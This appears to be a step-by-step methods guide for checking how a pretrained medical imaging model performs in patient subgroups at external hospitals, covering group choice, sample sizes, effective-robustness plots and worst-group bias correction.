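A study of a pretrained model can check patient groups using the same comparison models it uses for the overall baseline. The main extra requirement is information about the external patients.

1. **Choose the groups before looking at the pretrained model's external results.** Age and sex are usually available, and race sometimes is. Clinical groups may matter more, such as patients with small tumours, an earlier operation or a chest tube. Each group should have a reason behind it, for instance a suspected shortcut or a type of patient who was rare in the training data.

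2. **Count the diseased and healthy patients in every group.** With 100 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 0.80 has a 95% interval of about ±8 points, and with 400 it is about ±4. If a group is too small, it is better to report it as untested than to merge it with a group that has little in common with it.

3. **Plot external performance in each group against overall internal performance, using only the comparison models.** This shows whether choosing a better model at home helps these patients elsewhere. A flat or falling line is a warning even if the overall line rises steeply. Falling lines do occur in medical data, as Teney and colleagues found on Camelyon17.

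4. **Plot external performance in each group against internal performance in the same group.** Where the comparison models follow a line, the pretrained model's distance from it is its effective robustness for those patients. Where they don't, a comparison between models with matched internal performance in that group is safer. If the training data came from several hospitals, these plots should also show each training hospital separately, because pooling hospitals can introduce shortcuts of its own.

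5. **Report every group, and give the worst one prominence.** Readers need its external performance as well as its effective robustness, since a model can be above a very low line.

6. **Allow for having picked the worst result.** If a model performs equally well in ten separate groups, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the lowest of the ten will be about 3 points too low on average. The bootstrap should therefore repeat the choice of the worst group in every sample. Testing that group again in new patients is better still.

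7. **Use a search such as OODSelect only to suggest further groups.** The search should use one half of the external patients. Radiologists can then check the labels of the selected images and try to describe what the patients have in common. If they can, the researchers should apply that description to the other half, including patients whom the search would never have selected, and fit a new line there.
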